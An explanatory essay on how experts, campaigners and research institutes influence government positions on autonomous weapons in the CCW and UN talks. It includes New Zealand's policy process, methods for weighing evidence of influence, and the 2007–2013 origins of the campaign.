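# How Technical Experts Shape Government Positions on Autonomous Weapons and Military AI

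## How a government arrives at a position on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some have existed for a long time. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic mode, because missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each burst. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) said in reply to a public records request that the Phalanx was its only autonomous weapon system and had been in service for decades. Governments still disagree about whether new rules should cover defensive systems like it. They worry more about weapons that search a wide area for vehicles or people, in places where civilians live.

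Governments have discussed autonomous weapons together since 2013. Few of the diplomats who speak in these discussions have a background in robotics or the law of targeting. They depend on colleagues in other ministries and on outsiders: research institutes, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and companies. How much an outsider can achieve depends a good deal on the process a government uses to reach its position and on the international meeting the position is for.

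### The treaty, the expert group and the General Assembly

Most of the discussion takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The main text covers general provisions and procedure, while five protocols set rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A CCW treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore be a sixth protocol. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks from 2024, pointed out in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a May 2025 briefing to UN delegates, that the CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties.

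In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons. The name is misleading, since the group consists of government delegations rather than experts chosen for their knowledge. Governments outside the treaty, the Red Cross, non-governmental organisations and academics may attend as observers. A former member of the US delegation wrote in Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder* that 80 to 100 governments usually attend.

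The GGE decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no delegation objects. The same former delegate said that negotiation of the annual report often runs late into the last night, that the chair judges which provisions to fight for and which to give up, and that much-discussed passages are cut because a delegation will not accept them. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the group met for three sessions in 2021 but could not agree even on how to reflect its deliberations, so the chair annexed a personal summary instead. An expert who persuades sixty delegations to support a sentence may therefore still fail to get it adopted if another delegation has instructions to object.

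A government that wants to put an idea before the GGE submits a working paper, a written proposal made alone or with other governments. Governments have submitted dozens, including some complete draft protocols. The GGE's mandate requires it to take into account proposals by treaty parties, among other material, but does not mention proposals by observers. An outsider with a draft therefore looks for a government willing to submit it.

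Until 2023 the parties renewed the mandate every year, and anything not agreed by consensus by the end of the second week was lost. They then agreed on a mandate for 2024 to 2026, under which the group was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could end up in a treaty or a non-binding declaration. To preserve work between sessions, in den Bosch wrote a rolling text, a draft that the chair revises after each session, and called it a "best guess" at what the elements might look like. It had five parts: a working characterisation of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped the chair collect comments from delegations and capitals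 during and between sessions.

The rolling text's main predecessor was a set of eleven guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019, ten of which it had drawn up the year before. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principle added in 2019 is that human–machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. Under others, states should review the legality of new weapons, assess risks during design and testing, and guard against terrorists acquiring the technology. One discourages describing the machines as if they were persons, and another protects civilian research. The principles largely restate duties that governments already accepted, which helps to explain why nobody blocked them. They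 did not settle the question that divided the group, which was whether to negotiate a treaty, issue a political declaration, clarify how existing law applies, or do nothing further.

Governments that wanted a treaty also opened a second track at the UN General Assembly in New York, which includes every UN member and decides by majority vote, so no single state can block it. Austria led the effort behind the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report that this resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments "and others", which let outside organisations put their arguments on a UN record without going through a government. Two more resolutions followed, in 2024 and 2025, along with informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The sponsors presented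 all this as support for the GGE because a small group of mostly Western governments regards the CCW as the only proper forum for the subject.

The second track also ensured that the subject would keep a place on an international agenda if the GGE's mandate was not renewed. Mei Ching Liu, in *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas*, notes that the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted the 2023 draft before the CCW parties had renewed that mandate. Liu argues that this fallback gave even the opponents of a treaty a reason to let the GGE succeed, since a failure would have sent the treaty's supporters to a forum without a veto. The group agreed on its elements in September 2026; AFP's report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), put the number of countries at nearly 130.

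| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | CCW parties decide to hold informal meetings of experts |
| 2014–2016 | Three informal expert meetings in Geneva |
| December 2016 | A CCW review conference sets up the GGE |
| November 2017 | First GGE session |
| 2019 | GGE adopts eleven guiding principles |
| 2023 | First General Assembly resolution; CCW parties agree on a three-year GGE mandate |
| 2024 | Work on the rolling text begins |
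| May 2025 | Informal consultations in New York |
| September 2026 | GGE agrees on a set of elements |
| November 2026 | Seventh CCW Review Conference decides on the next stage |

The review conference agreed to further talks but did not decide whether the outcome would be binding, as CNA reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

### One position, from draft to statement

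The position a delegation presents in these meetings is the result of a process that began months or years earlier in its capital. New Zealand has published enough documents for an outsider to trace most of that process for one of its positions.

A position normally begins with a desk officer, the foreign ministry official responsible for the subject. The officer gathers what other governments have said, what the law requires and what the public thinks, then writes a draft for ministers. Outsiders can contribute most easily at this stage, because no minister has yet committed to anything and the officer needs material. New Zealand went through this process in 2021, at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT), under the disarmament minister Phil Twyford. The ministry commissioned a survey of 2,000 New Zealanders, of whom 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. It also consulted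 campaigners, academics, technical experts and businesses, according to MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024). Tech New Zealand's *Forming New Zealand's policy approach to autonomous weapons systems* (2021) is an invitation to an evening in June at which people from the technology sector could give their views to Twyford and the ministry's officials. Admission was free for members of the AI Forum, an industry body, and cost others $25. In August Twyford discussed the subject with campaigners at Parliament.

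The draft then goes to the other ministries with a stake in it, above all defence. Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups. Those who discussed which ministry leads said that positions tend to put humanitarian concerns and risks first when it is the foreign ministry, and to stress military usefulness when it is the defence ministry. In New Zealand the foreign ministry led, but RNZ's 2021 commentary *NZ could take a global lead* named the armed forces' need to work with allies as a major obstacle for Twyford. The eventual policy addressed that concern, and Twyford presented it, in RNZ's *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots*, as compatible with "interoperability with key defence partners" and with the interests of the technology sector.

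Other governments handle this stage more formally. Luxembourg's cabinet set up an interministerial working group in July 2022 to propose a national position, and Chronicle.lu (2023) reported that the defence minister presented its results in September 2023. Outsiders can also take part in the negotiation between ministries, but they need different knowledge, because defence officials want to know how a rule would affect equipment they own or plan to buy. An expert who has spoken only to the foreign ministry may never hear the defence ministry's objections.

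The next step is the decision, which in New Zealand went as high as a Cabinet committee under the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, on 16 November 2021. New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute of that meeting, records the compromise between the ministries. Ministers noted that some autonomous weapons offer military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners are pursuing them. They also noted serious legal, ethical and security risks. They then agreed that the country would advocate a legally binding instrument to prohibit systems too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal and ethical requirements, and to control the rest. They would accept non-binding guidelines as interim steps.

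A decision of this kind becomes the delegation's instructions, which set out what it may support, what it must resist, and how much room it has to negotiate. The committee also told officials to seek a "forward-leaning mandate" for the GGE at the review conference in December 2021. Outsiders rarely take part at this stage, but they can still reach the politicians to whom ministers answer. The Dutch parliament called for binding international rules in 2019, and the parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 wrote a policy on autonomous weapons into their coalition agreement.

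The delegation then makes statements, comments on the chair's draft, and signs papers and joint statements with other delegations. Joint statements matter most to governments that cannot send a lawyer and an engineer to every session. In September 2025 Brazil read one out on behalf of 42 countries, which called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries favoured negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Outsiders can take the floor as observers, hold briefings beside the meeting and talk to delegates in the corridor. They are most likely to influence a delegation on points its instructions do not cover. Where the instructions are firm, a delegate convinced by an expert can do little except ask their government for new ones.

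New Zealand's attempt in December 2021 had a modest result. The review conference agreed that the GGE would continue in 2022, and the group produced a relatively brief report that year. The instruction to New Zealand's officials remained in force after this setback. In October 2026, almost five years after ministers had agreed to advocate a binding instrument, New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in formally proposing to negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027. Løvold (2026) describes the proposal in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*.

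A government also revises its position, or at least checks it, when circumstances change. New Zealand's new government reconfirmed the 2021 position in January 2024, soon after taking office. The foreign ministry had created a standing working group through which outsiders could help work out the details between such reviews. According to the ministry's website, the group brought officials from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry, the armed forces and the police together with up to eight people from universities, industry, civil society and Māori communities. It was to meet online for one day four times a year, and the outsiders would receive a modest daily fee.

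In July 2024 the ministry paused the group. RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024) reported that the ministry cited "resourcing constraints" but conceded that the small fees were the only financial cost. The responsible minister, Todd McClay, instead blamed slow international progress. Thomas Gregory, a member from the University of Auckland, said that the group had heard nothing from the ministry for months and that he knew of no other body giving the government such expert opinion. The ministry's policy summary, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still lists the meetings as paused. New Zealand co-sponsored the October 2026 proposal anyway, so its broad position evidently did not depend on the group's continued advice, though the details might have been different with it.

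The order of these steps varies. In the United States, much of the position is set out in a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The defence department wrote the directive for its own use, but American diplomats also argue from it in Geneva. An outsider who wanted to change the American position would therefore have to consider the directive as well as the delegation.

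### Who the outsiders are

Research institutes perhaps have the widest access to governments and the least publicity. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body within the UN, works in Geneva near the delegations and relies mostly on voluntary contributions from governments. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), where Blanchard and Goussac work, is independent of the UN. Their study is a fair example of how such an institute operates. Officials from every region spoke to them in confidence, and the foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the work and were among its intended readers. Such funding helps an institute get a hearing, but it also gives the institute a reason to avoid recommendations that the ministries would find unusable. The study set out options and did not advocate a single solution.

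The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a standing no other outsider shares. The Geneva Conventions, the core treaties of international humanitarian law, give it a recognised role in wartime, and governments are used to hearing from its lawyers on what the law requires. It observes the GGE and talks to governments privately, and in October 2023 its president joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for treaty negotiations.

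Campaign coalitions work more openly. The largest, Stop Killer Robots, unites non-governmental organisations that want a treaty. Its members attend the GGE as observers, lobby at home and track stated positions. Automated Decision Research, which is linked to the campaign, counts the supporters of negotiations. Some advocacy groups also bring governments together. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, helped host a forum in New York in September 2026, at which ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026) lists six governments and the ICRC among the other sponsors.

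Academic scientists can attend the GGE, whose mandate includes bringing in legal, military and technological expertise. They also advise their own governments, as the computer scientists in New Zealand's working group did, and some express their views through a campaign or an open letter. Scientists have knowledge that diplomats lack, but they rarely have time to follow two sessions a year for a decade.

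Companies know the most about what the systems can do but have the least visible role in Geneva. When in den Bosch thanked the GGE's observers in 2025, the list included observer states, the ICRC, non-governmental and international organisations, and academia, but not companies. They have better access to governments in capitals, through trade associations, consultations and the defence ministries that buy from them, which makes their influence harder to trace.

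None of these outsiders can block a text or vote on one, and they depend on governments even for access to the discussions. In its 2024 submission, MFAT complained that international organisations and civil society had recently found it harder in practice to access CCW discussions. It added that earlier advances in weapons regulation often came only after such groups had provided new evidence and arguments.

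### Epistemic communities

Political scientists call a group of experts that shapes policy through its knowledge an "epistemic community". Peter Haas's 1992 paper *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* gives the standard definition, which is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy in that field requires. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would relieve it, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas expected such groups to matter most when governments are uncertain about a technical problem and do not yet know what their own interests are.

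Shared beliefs about causes distinguish an epistemic community from a lobby, whose members want the same outcome and can use whichever argument serves it. Haas held that an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if its causal beliefs turned out to be wrong. By that standard, neither a campaign coalition nor a trade association is an epistemic community, though some of the coalition's members may belong to one. The lawyers, roboticists and policy researchers who have followed the GGE for years come closer to being one. They know one another's work and mostly agree that existing law applies, but they disagree on whether it suffices and how much human involvement it requires.

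Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, published alongside Haas's article, is the classic study of such a community in security policy. In the late 1950s a circle of American strategists, economists and physicists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, worked out a theory of nuclear arms control. They reasoned that each superpower was safer if the other could also survive a first strike and retaliate, since neither would then gain by attacking first. Missile defences could therefore be dangerous, because a side that felt protected might be tempted to strike, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Members of the circle and people close to it took posts in the Kennedy administration, and their ideas became part of how American officials thought. The ideas also reached Soviet counterparts through scientific meetings and official talks. Adler traced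 them into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited both countries' missile defences.

Adler's account allows for other causes. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly, and both governments had their own reasons to limit them. He argues that the experts led the governments to see a limit as a gain in security, when they might otherwise have seen it as a concession. He also found that the experts were never united, but that their factions agreed on enough to stand together against their rivals. Researchers on autonomous weapons may therefore not need to agree on everything to have influence. But their task is harder in another respect, because any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a new protocol. The 1972 treaty needed the consent of only two governments, and the experts Adler studied had colleagues inside one of them.

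## How to tell whether expert advice changed a government's position

Adler traced the arms control experts' ideas step by step into a treaty. Most claims of influence over autonomous weapons policy rest on much less evidence. Typically an organisation publishes a recommendation, a government later says something similar, and the organisation reports a success. The government may well have listened, but it may also have reached the view by itself or taken it from someone else. An expert influenced a position only if the government would otherwise have said or done something different. Nobody can observe what it would have done, so a reader has to judge from the evidence that influence usually leaves.

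### Five things that "influence" can mean

Claims of influence are often vague about what changed. There are at least five possible results, and each needs its own evidence.

| Result | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Attention | The government raises the subject, attends meetings or asks for briefings |
| Vocabulary | Its statements use the expert's terms or definitions |
| Stated position | It supports or opposes something that it did not before |
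| Vote or negotiating conduct | It votes differently, co-sponsors a text, or drops an objection |
| Weapons policy | It changes what its armed forces buy, test or may use |

Success at one of these does not show success at the next. China, for example, uses the term "meaningful human control", as campaigners do, but supports a different policy. Campaigners use the term to mean that a person must understand and influence an attack enough to be responsible for it. China has told the GGE that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But it also told the UN in 2024 that general prohibitions and restrictions could undermine legitimate defence, and it proposed to ban only "unacceptable" systems (Automated Decision Research, *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons*,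 2024).

Votes can also mislead. The General Assembly's 2023 resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, as WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* records. But a government could vote for it because it wanted the Secretary-General to collect views, without wanting a treaty. Of the submissions he received, 35 clearly supported negotiating one. Many of the 152 governments sent no reply, so 35 is not a full count of supporters, but the gap is a reason not to treat a vote for the resolution as a vote for a treaty.

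Weapons policy is the hardest to change. Several governments told the UN that some air and missile defence systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons because they are defensive and their algorithms are deterministic. A government that takes this view can call for strict rules and still keep every such weapon it owns. New Zealand has advocated a treaty since 2021 and has kept the Phalanx in service. Conversely, an engineer might persuade a defence ministry to test its systems more thoroughly without changing what the country's diplomats say in Geneva.

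### The documents available for comparison

The most convenient source is the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88). In February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asked governments for their views and sent similar requests to international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. It reproduced the replies received by 25 May in annexes, which fill most of the report's 179 pages, and promised to post later ones online. Because governments and outsiders answered similar requests in the same months, a reader can compare their wording. For instance, the report includes both New Zealand's reply and one from Peace Movement Aotearoa and the New Zealand branch of Stop Killer Robots.

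The report's opening summary is less useful for this purpose because it describes what "several States" or "many States" thought without naming them. Readers have to consult the annexes to find out which State held which view. The annexes contain 28 replies from civil society, some of them joint, but the contents list does not include any companies. A comparison that relied on this report would therefore miss any influence that industry had.

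Automated Decision Research published a content analysis of the replies in August 2024. It counted 91, of which 58 came from states, groups of states or international organisations. Of those 58:

- 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation
- 36 supported a standard of human control
- 35 supported negotiating a legally binding instrument
- 27 considered the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum
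- 12 referred to a need to prohibit systems that target people

The analysis at one point describes all 58 submissions as coming from individual states, although only 49 did. The 35 supporters of a binding instrument make up 60% of 58 but would be 71% of 49. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* then reported the 47 submissions as 47 states. The analysis also comes from an interested party, since Stop Killer Robots calls Automated Decision Research "our research and monitoring team" in *New publication summarises State submissions to the UN Secretary-General's report*. These problems don't make the counts wrong, and anyone can check them against the annexes, but the counts don't show where governments got the positions they stated in 2024.

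Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* found much agreement among governments that use different wording. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which the campaign funded, examined transcripts of the 2024 GGE sessions and identified deadlocks over how to put human control into practice. Both can be right, because governments may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it. An expert who helped produce the agreement may not have helped resolve the deadlocks.

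To find out what a government thought before an expert approached it, a reader needs documents from before that contact. *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (Lewis, 2020) gathers statements, working papers and domestic documents up to September 2020. The title includes "apparently" because some of the evidence is indirect. Angola, for example, appears only because statements by the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, two large diplomatic blocs, may reflect its views. A bloc's statement is weak evidence of what any one member's ministry thinks.

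The GGE's papers are the most detailed source for recent years. They include working papers, which identify the governments that submitted them, and successive dated versions of the rolling text. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains a second set of replies to the UN. Its subject is broader, but readers can use it to check whether a government still used a phrase a year later.

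### What texts, dates and interviews can show

Text comparison works best when the shared wording is long or unusual, or when the government names its source. Some governments drew on the ICRC's working definition of an autonomous weapon in their 2024 replies, which is good evidence that the ICRC influenced their vocabulary. A short, popular phrase is much weaker evidence. Austria, Brazil and Costa Rica all used the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2024, as did Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), but the phrase had been common in these discussions for years, so the match does not show that any of the three took it from the campaign.

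It can also be impossible to tell who wrote a passage. Eleven European governments are behind a joint 2025 working paper in UNODA's list, and outsiders cannot see which government or adviser supplied a given sentence. Drafts of GGE texts can be just as hard to attribute. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* describes an ICRC complaint that one draft contained language from closed-door consultations that most delegations had not seen.

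Even when expert advice clearly changes a draft, the change may not last. An earlier rolling text required states to ensure that the effects of the weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. By January 2026 that requirement was gone, and Human Rights Watch called for its return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). A claim about the rolling text should therefore give the date of the version it refers to.

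Dates can rule out a claim of influence, since advice cannot have caused a decision that came before it, but they are much weaker evidence that advice caused a later decision. Human Rights Watch (2024) dated its reply to the Secretary-General 6 May, when many governments were presumably still writing theirs, so the order of publication cannot show who borrowed from whom. Over a longer period, 42 states backed Brazil's joint statement in September 2025 and 76 supported negotiations a year later, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The campaign had asked for a treaty throughout, so its work came before all these changes but does not by itself explain their timing. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is a running total of supporters.

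A sequence of events is much more persuasive when it is short and specific, as when a ministry's draft lacks a provision on Monday, an expert briefs officials on Tuesday, and the provision appears in Thursday's draft. This evidence is normally in internal files, so public records requests can be more useful than rereading public statements.

Interviews can reveal what the files leave out, such as which report an official read and what the alternatives were. Officials may speak more frankly in confidence, as in SIPRI's interviews, but readers then cannot check what they said. An official who names a report when asked "Where did this paragraph come from?" gives much better evidence than one who says yes to "Did our report help?", because the first question does not suggest an answer.

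### Where false claims of influence come from

Advocates may honestly credit themselves with changing a government's position because they know about their own meetings with a ministry but rarely about everyone else's. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, describes the same bias among professional evaluators, who may investigate a government's contacts with the organisation they are assessing and neglect its contacts with others. A simple check is to ask who else was advising the ministry at the time and investigate them just as thoroughly.

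Diplomats may call a briefing invaluable out of politeness, since they will meet the same campaigners and researchers at the next session. Befani warns against treating praise from an official on good terms with an organisation as conclusive, because the official may have other motives for giving it. Thanks from a delegation that ignored the advice in its next statement should count for very little.

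An expert and a government sometimes use similar language because both took it from a third party. Austria held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, less than four weeks before the UN's deadline for replies. Austria reported that more than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, the ICRC, industry, academia and civil society. If a government and a research institute used similar language that May, both may have picked it up in Vienna. The rolling text can have the same effect. The GGE's chair describes it in a United Nations transcript as a synthesis of governments' proposals and the group's earlier work, so a delegation that seems to echo an expert may have taken its wording from the chair's text instead.

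A government may also cite experts to support a view it already held. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that Brazil submitted a working paper that year on possible uses of a robotics standard from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Brazil had already called for technical standards in its 2024 reply to the UN. The citation doesn't show whether the engineers' work had shaped Brazil's thinking at an earlier stage or was just a convenient example of something Brazil already wanted.

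Funding makes the direction of influence still harder to establish, so readers should check whether a government that cites a study also paid for it. In December 2016 an expert gave CCW delegates a briefing paper arguing that "appropriate human judgment", the American term, meant essentially the same as "meaningful human control". In a later article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the expert noted that Canada's Department of National Defence had supported the work. In its 2024 reply to the UN, Canada treated "human involvement" as covering both human judgment and human control. The paper may have influenced that position, but the department may have supported the paper because it already wanted to reconcile the two terms. Other delegations had also discussed both terms at length by 2024.

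### Weighing the evidence: a worked example

Process tracing is a method for handling this kind of uncertainty. The investigator breaks a causal claim into steps, asks what evidence each step would have left, and looks for it. Befani recommends starting with a narrow claim. "The institute influenced the ministry" is too vague to test, but an investigator can test whether the ministry used the institute's briefing or somebody else's to write a particular paragraph.

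The investigator then judges each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. In Befani's illustrative figures, broad similarity between two documents has a 95% chance of appearing if one influenced the other and a 50% chance if it did not. Finding it raises an investigator's confidence from 50% to only 66%. Not finding it is far more informative and lowers confidence from 50% to 9%. Long passages of identical text, by contrast, appear in only half of the cases of real influence but in 5% of the others, so finding them raises confidence from 50% to 91%, while their absence proves little.

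Now take an imaginary institute that briefs a foreign ministry, which later uses a phrase from the briefing in a submission. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Before looking at the evidence, the investigator gives the claim of influence a probability of 0.30, because ministries receive many briefings and ignore most of them. The phrase has a 0.8 chance of appearing if the briefing influenced the submission and a 0.4 chance if it did not, since other people use it too. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

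(0.30 × 0.8) ÷ (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.46

The investigator then asks an official where the paragraph came from, and the official names the briefing before the investigator mentions it. The chance of this is 0.6 if the influence was real and 0.1 if it was not. The calculation is easier to follow with 100 imaginary cases.

| Cases that remain | With influence | Without influence | Probability of influence |
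|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |
| The phrase appears | 24 | 28 | 0.46 |
| An official also confirms it unprompted | 14.4 | 2.8 | 0.84 |

The interview raised the probability more than the phrase did because it was six times as likely with expert influence as without it, while the phrase was only twice as likely. If the official had not mentioned the briefing, the probability would have fallen to 0.28, slightly below where it started. The result also depends on the starting probability, so an investigator who began at 0.10 would have reached only 0.57 on the same evidence.

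Multiplying the two pieces of evidence together to get 0.84 also assumes that they are independent once we know whether influence occurred, so that seeing the phrase would not help us predict what the official will say. A common source breaks this assumption. Suppose the institute and the ministry both learned the phrase at a conference. The official remembers the phrase, has recently seen it in the institute's briefing, and mistakenly names the briefing as the source. Mistaken confirmations would then occur mainly in cases where the phrase had already appeared.

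In the example, 7 of the 70 cases without influence produce a mistaken confirmation. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, these 7 are spread evenly, so only 2.8 of them fall among the 28 cases that contain the phrase. If all 7 fall there because of the common source, the final comparison is 14.4 cases with influence against 7 without, and the probability of influence is 0.67 instead of 0.84. It is lower because the second piece of evidence partly repeats the first.

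The same thing happens with interviews. Five officials who sat on one working group and agreed on an account of it are closer to one witness than to five, and Befani suggests treating such a group as a single observation. Separate sources are worth finding even if each is weak. Six independent pieces of evidence, each with a 0.6 chance of appearing if the advice had influence and a 0.4 chance if it did not, would raise the probability of influence from 0.50 to 0.92.

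A high probability that advice had an effect does not show how large the effect was. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. An investigator who reaches a probability of 0.84 can be fairly confident that the briefing changed the paragraph, but it may have changed only one adjective.

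## Getting governments to take up the question: scientists and campaigners

Outside experts have influenced autonomous weapons policy most clearly by getting governments to discuss the subject at all. Governments first debated it together on 30 May 2013. By mid-November, 44 of them had spoken about it in public, and the parties to the CCW had agreed to hold a meeting on it. A few scientists had been asking for such a discussion for six years, and a coalition of campaigners had been asking for about a year.

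### From a warning in 2007 to a mandate in 2013

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of advocacy, began calling for a global code of conduct on autonomous weapons in 2007. In 2009 Sharkey and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's founders first sought support from large disarmament organisations but did not get it, according to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns that included interviews with people who ran them.

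Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012 and, on 19 November, published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report reviewed the existing weapons that came closest to full autonomy. It argued that international humanitarian law requires judgements only a person can make, so governments should ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. A law professor who usually found common ground with Human Rights Watch publicly disputed its position.

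Two days before publication, Human Rights Watch and six other organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. The coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in London in April 2013, with a human-shaped robot handing out stickers in Parliament Square. It had 160 member organisations by May 2020 and later more than 200 (Heller, 2023).

Accounts of the campaign's founding differ. Hunt's (2020) handbook for campaigners dates it to October 2012 and includes ICRAC among the founders. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen do not list ICRAC among those at the November meeting, and they say that Human Rights Watch invited Sharkey to join later. The discrepancy matters for judging whether the scientists helped choose the campaign's aim or accepted one that others had chosen.

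Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, brought the subject to the UN in May 2013, when he presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the Human Rights Council. He asked all states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing, acquiring and using such robots, and argued that letting them kill people might denigrate the value of life.

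According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014), the campaign's own record, twenty governments responded to Heyns. Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that wanted the CCW to deal with the subject. In October, sixteen governments supported that idea at the General Assembly. The French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was about to chair the CCW's annual meeting, signalled that France would propose a mandate. The parties adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November.

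These governments wanted different outcomes. Pakistan called for a ban that year, while the United Kingdom and the United States later opposed one. The mandate was probably acceptable to all of them because it committed them only to four days of informal discussion and a report for which the chair alone would be responsible.

| Possible link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC's warnings led Human Rights Watch to act | ICRAC had sought support from large organisations, but Human Rights Watch acted three years after ICRAC was founded | Inferred |
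| Human Rights Watch and its partners created the campaign | Participants describe the founding meeting | Documented |
| *Losing Humanity* influenced Heyns | It appeared five months before Heyns's report | Inferred from timing |
| Heyns's report started the first debate among governments | Twenty governments responded when Heyns presented it | Documented |
| The debate led to the CCW mandate | Six governments named the CCW in the debate, and France, one of the six, then prepared a mandate | Sequence documented, cause likely |

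Heyns's report is dated 9 April 2013, two weeks before the campaign's launch, so the launch cannot have prompted it. Participants' memories also need checking against the dates. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that Human Rights Watch's report grew out of a warning in a 2013 UN report. But Human Rights Watch published its report, *Losing Humanity*, in 2012, so it could have influenced the UN report but not the reverse.

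### Why the large organisations waited

Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had followed autonomous weapons since 2007 as one of several cases for *'Lost' Causes* (2014), a book about why campaigners take up some problems and ignore others. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen summarise the book, Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, which in disarmament are Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. Smaller groups tend to join once a gatekeeper commits to an issue, and issues that the gatekeepers decline usually stay obscure.

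Both gatekeepers at first declined to take up autonomous weapons, calling the issue "too science-fiction". The weapons had no known victims, and in the spring of 2011 no non-governmental organisation had formally put them on its agenda. In Carpenter's account, that began to change when Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, discussed them in a speech in September 2011, and changed much more when Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012.

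Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that the gatekeepers had so much control. They note that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call for action, since he also asked the audience to consider whether such systems might cause fewer civilian casualties. They instead emphasise the role of a small circle of professional campaigners who had worked together against landmines and cluster munitions and took their methods with them as they moved between organisations. One of them, Richard Moyes, had wanted to campaign on autonomous weapons in 2008, but his employer at the time gave him little support. In 2011 Moyes and Thomas Nash, another veteran of the cluster munitions campaign, founded Article 36, a small group that on 5 March 2012 became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban.

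The issue had appeared in an internal Human Rights Watch planning memo in October 2011. The campaign's coordinator told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the memo circulated for about a year "with no particular urgency". They infer that Human Rights Watch acted when it did to keep a rival from defining the issue first.

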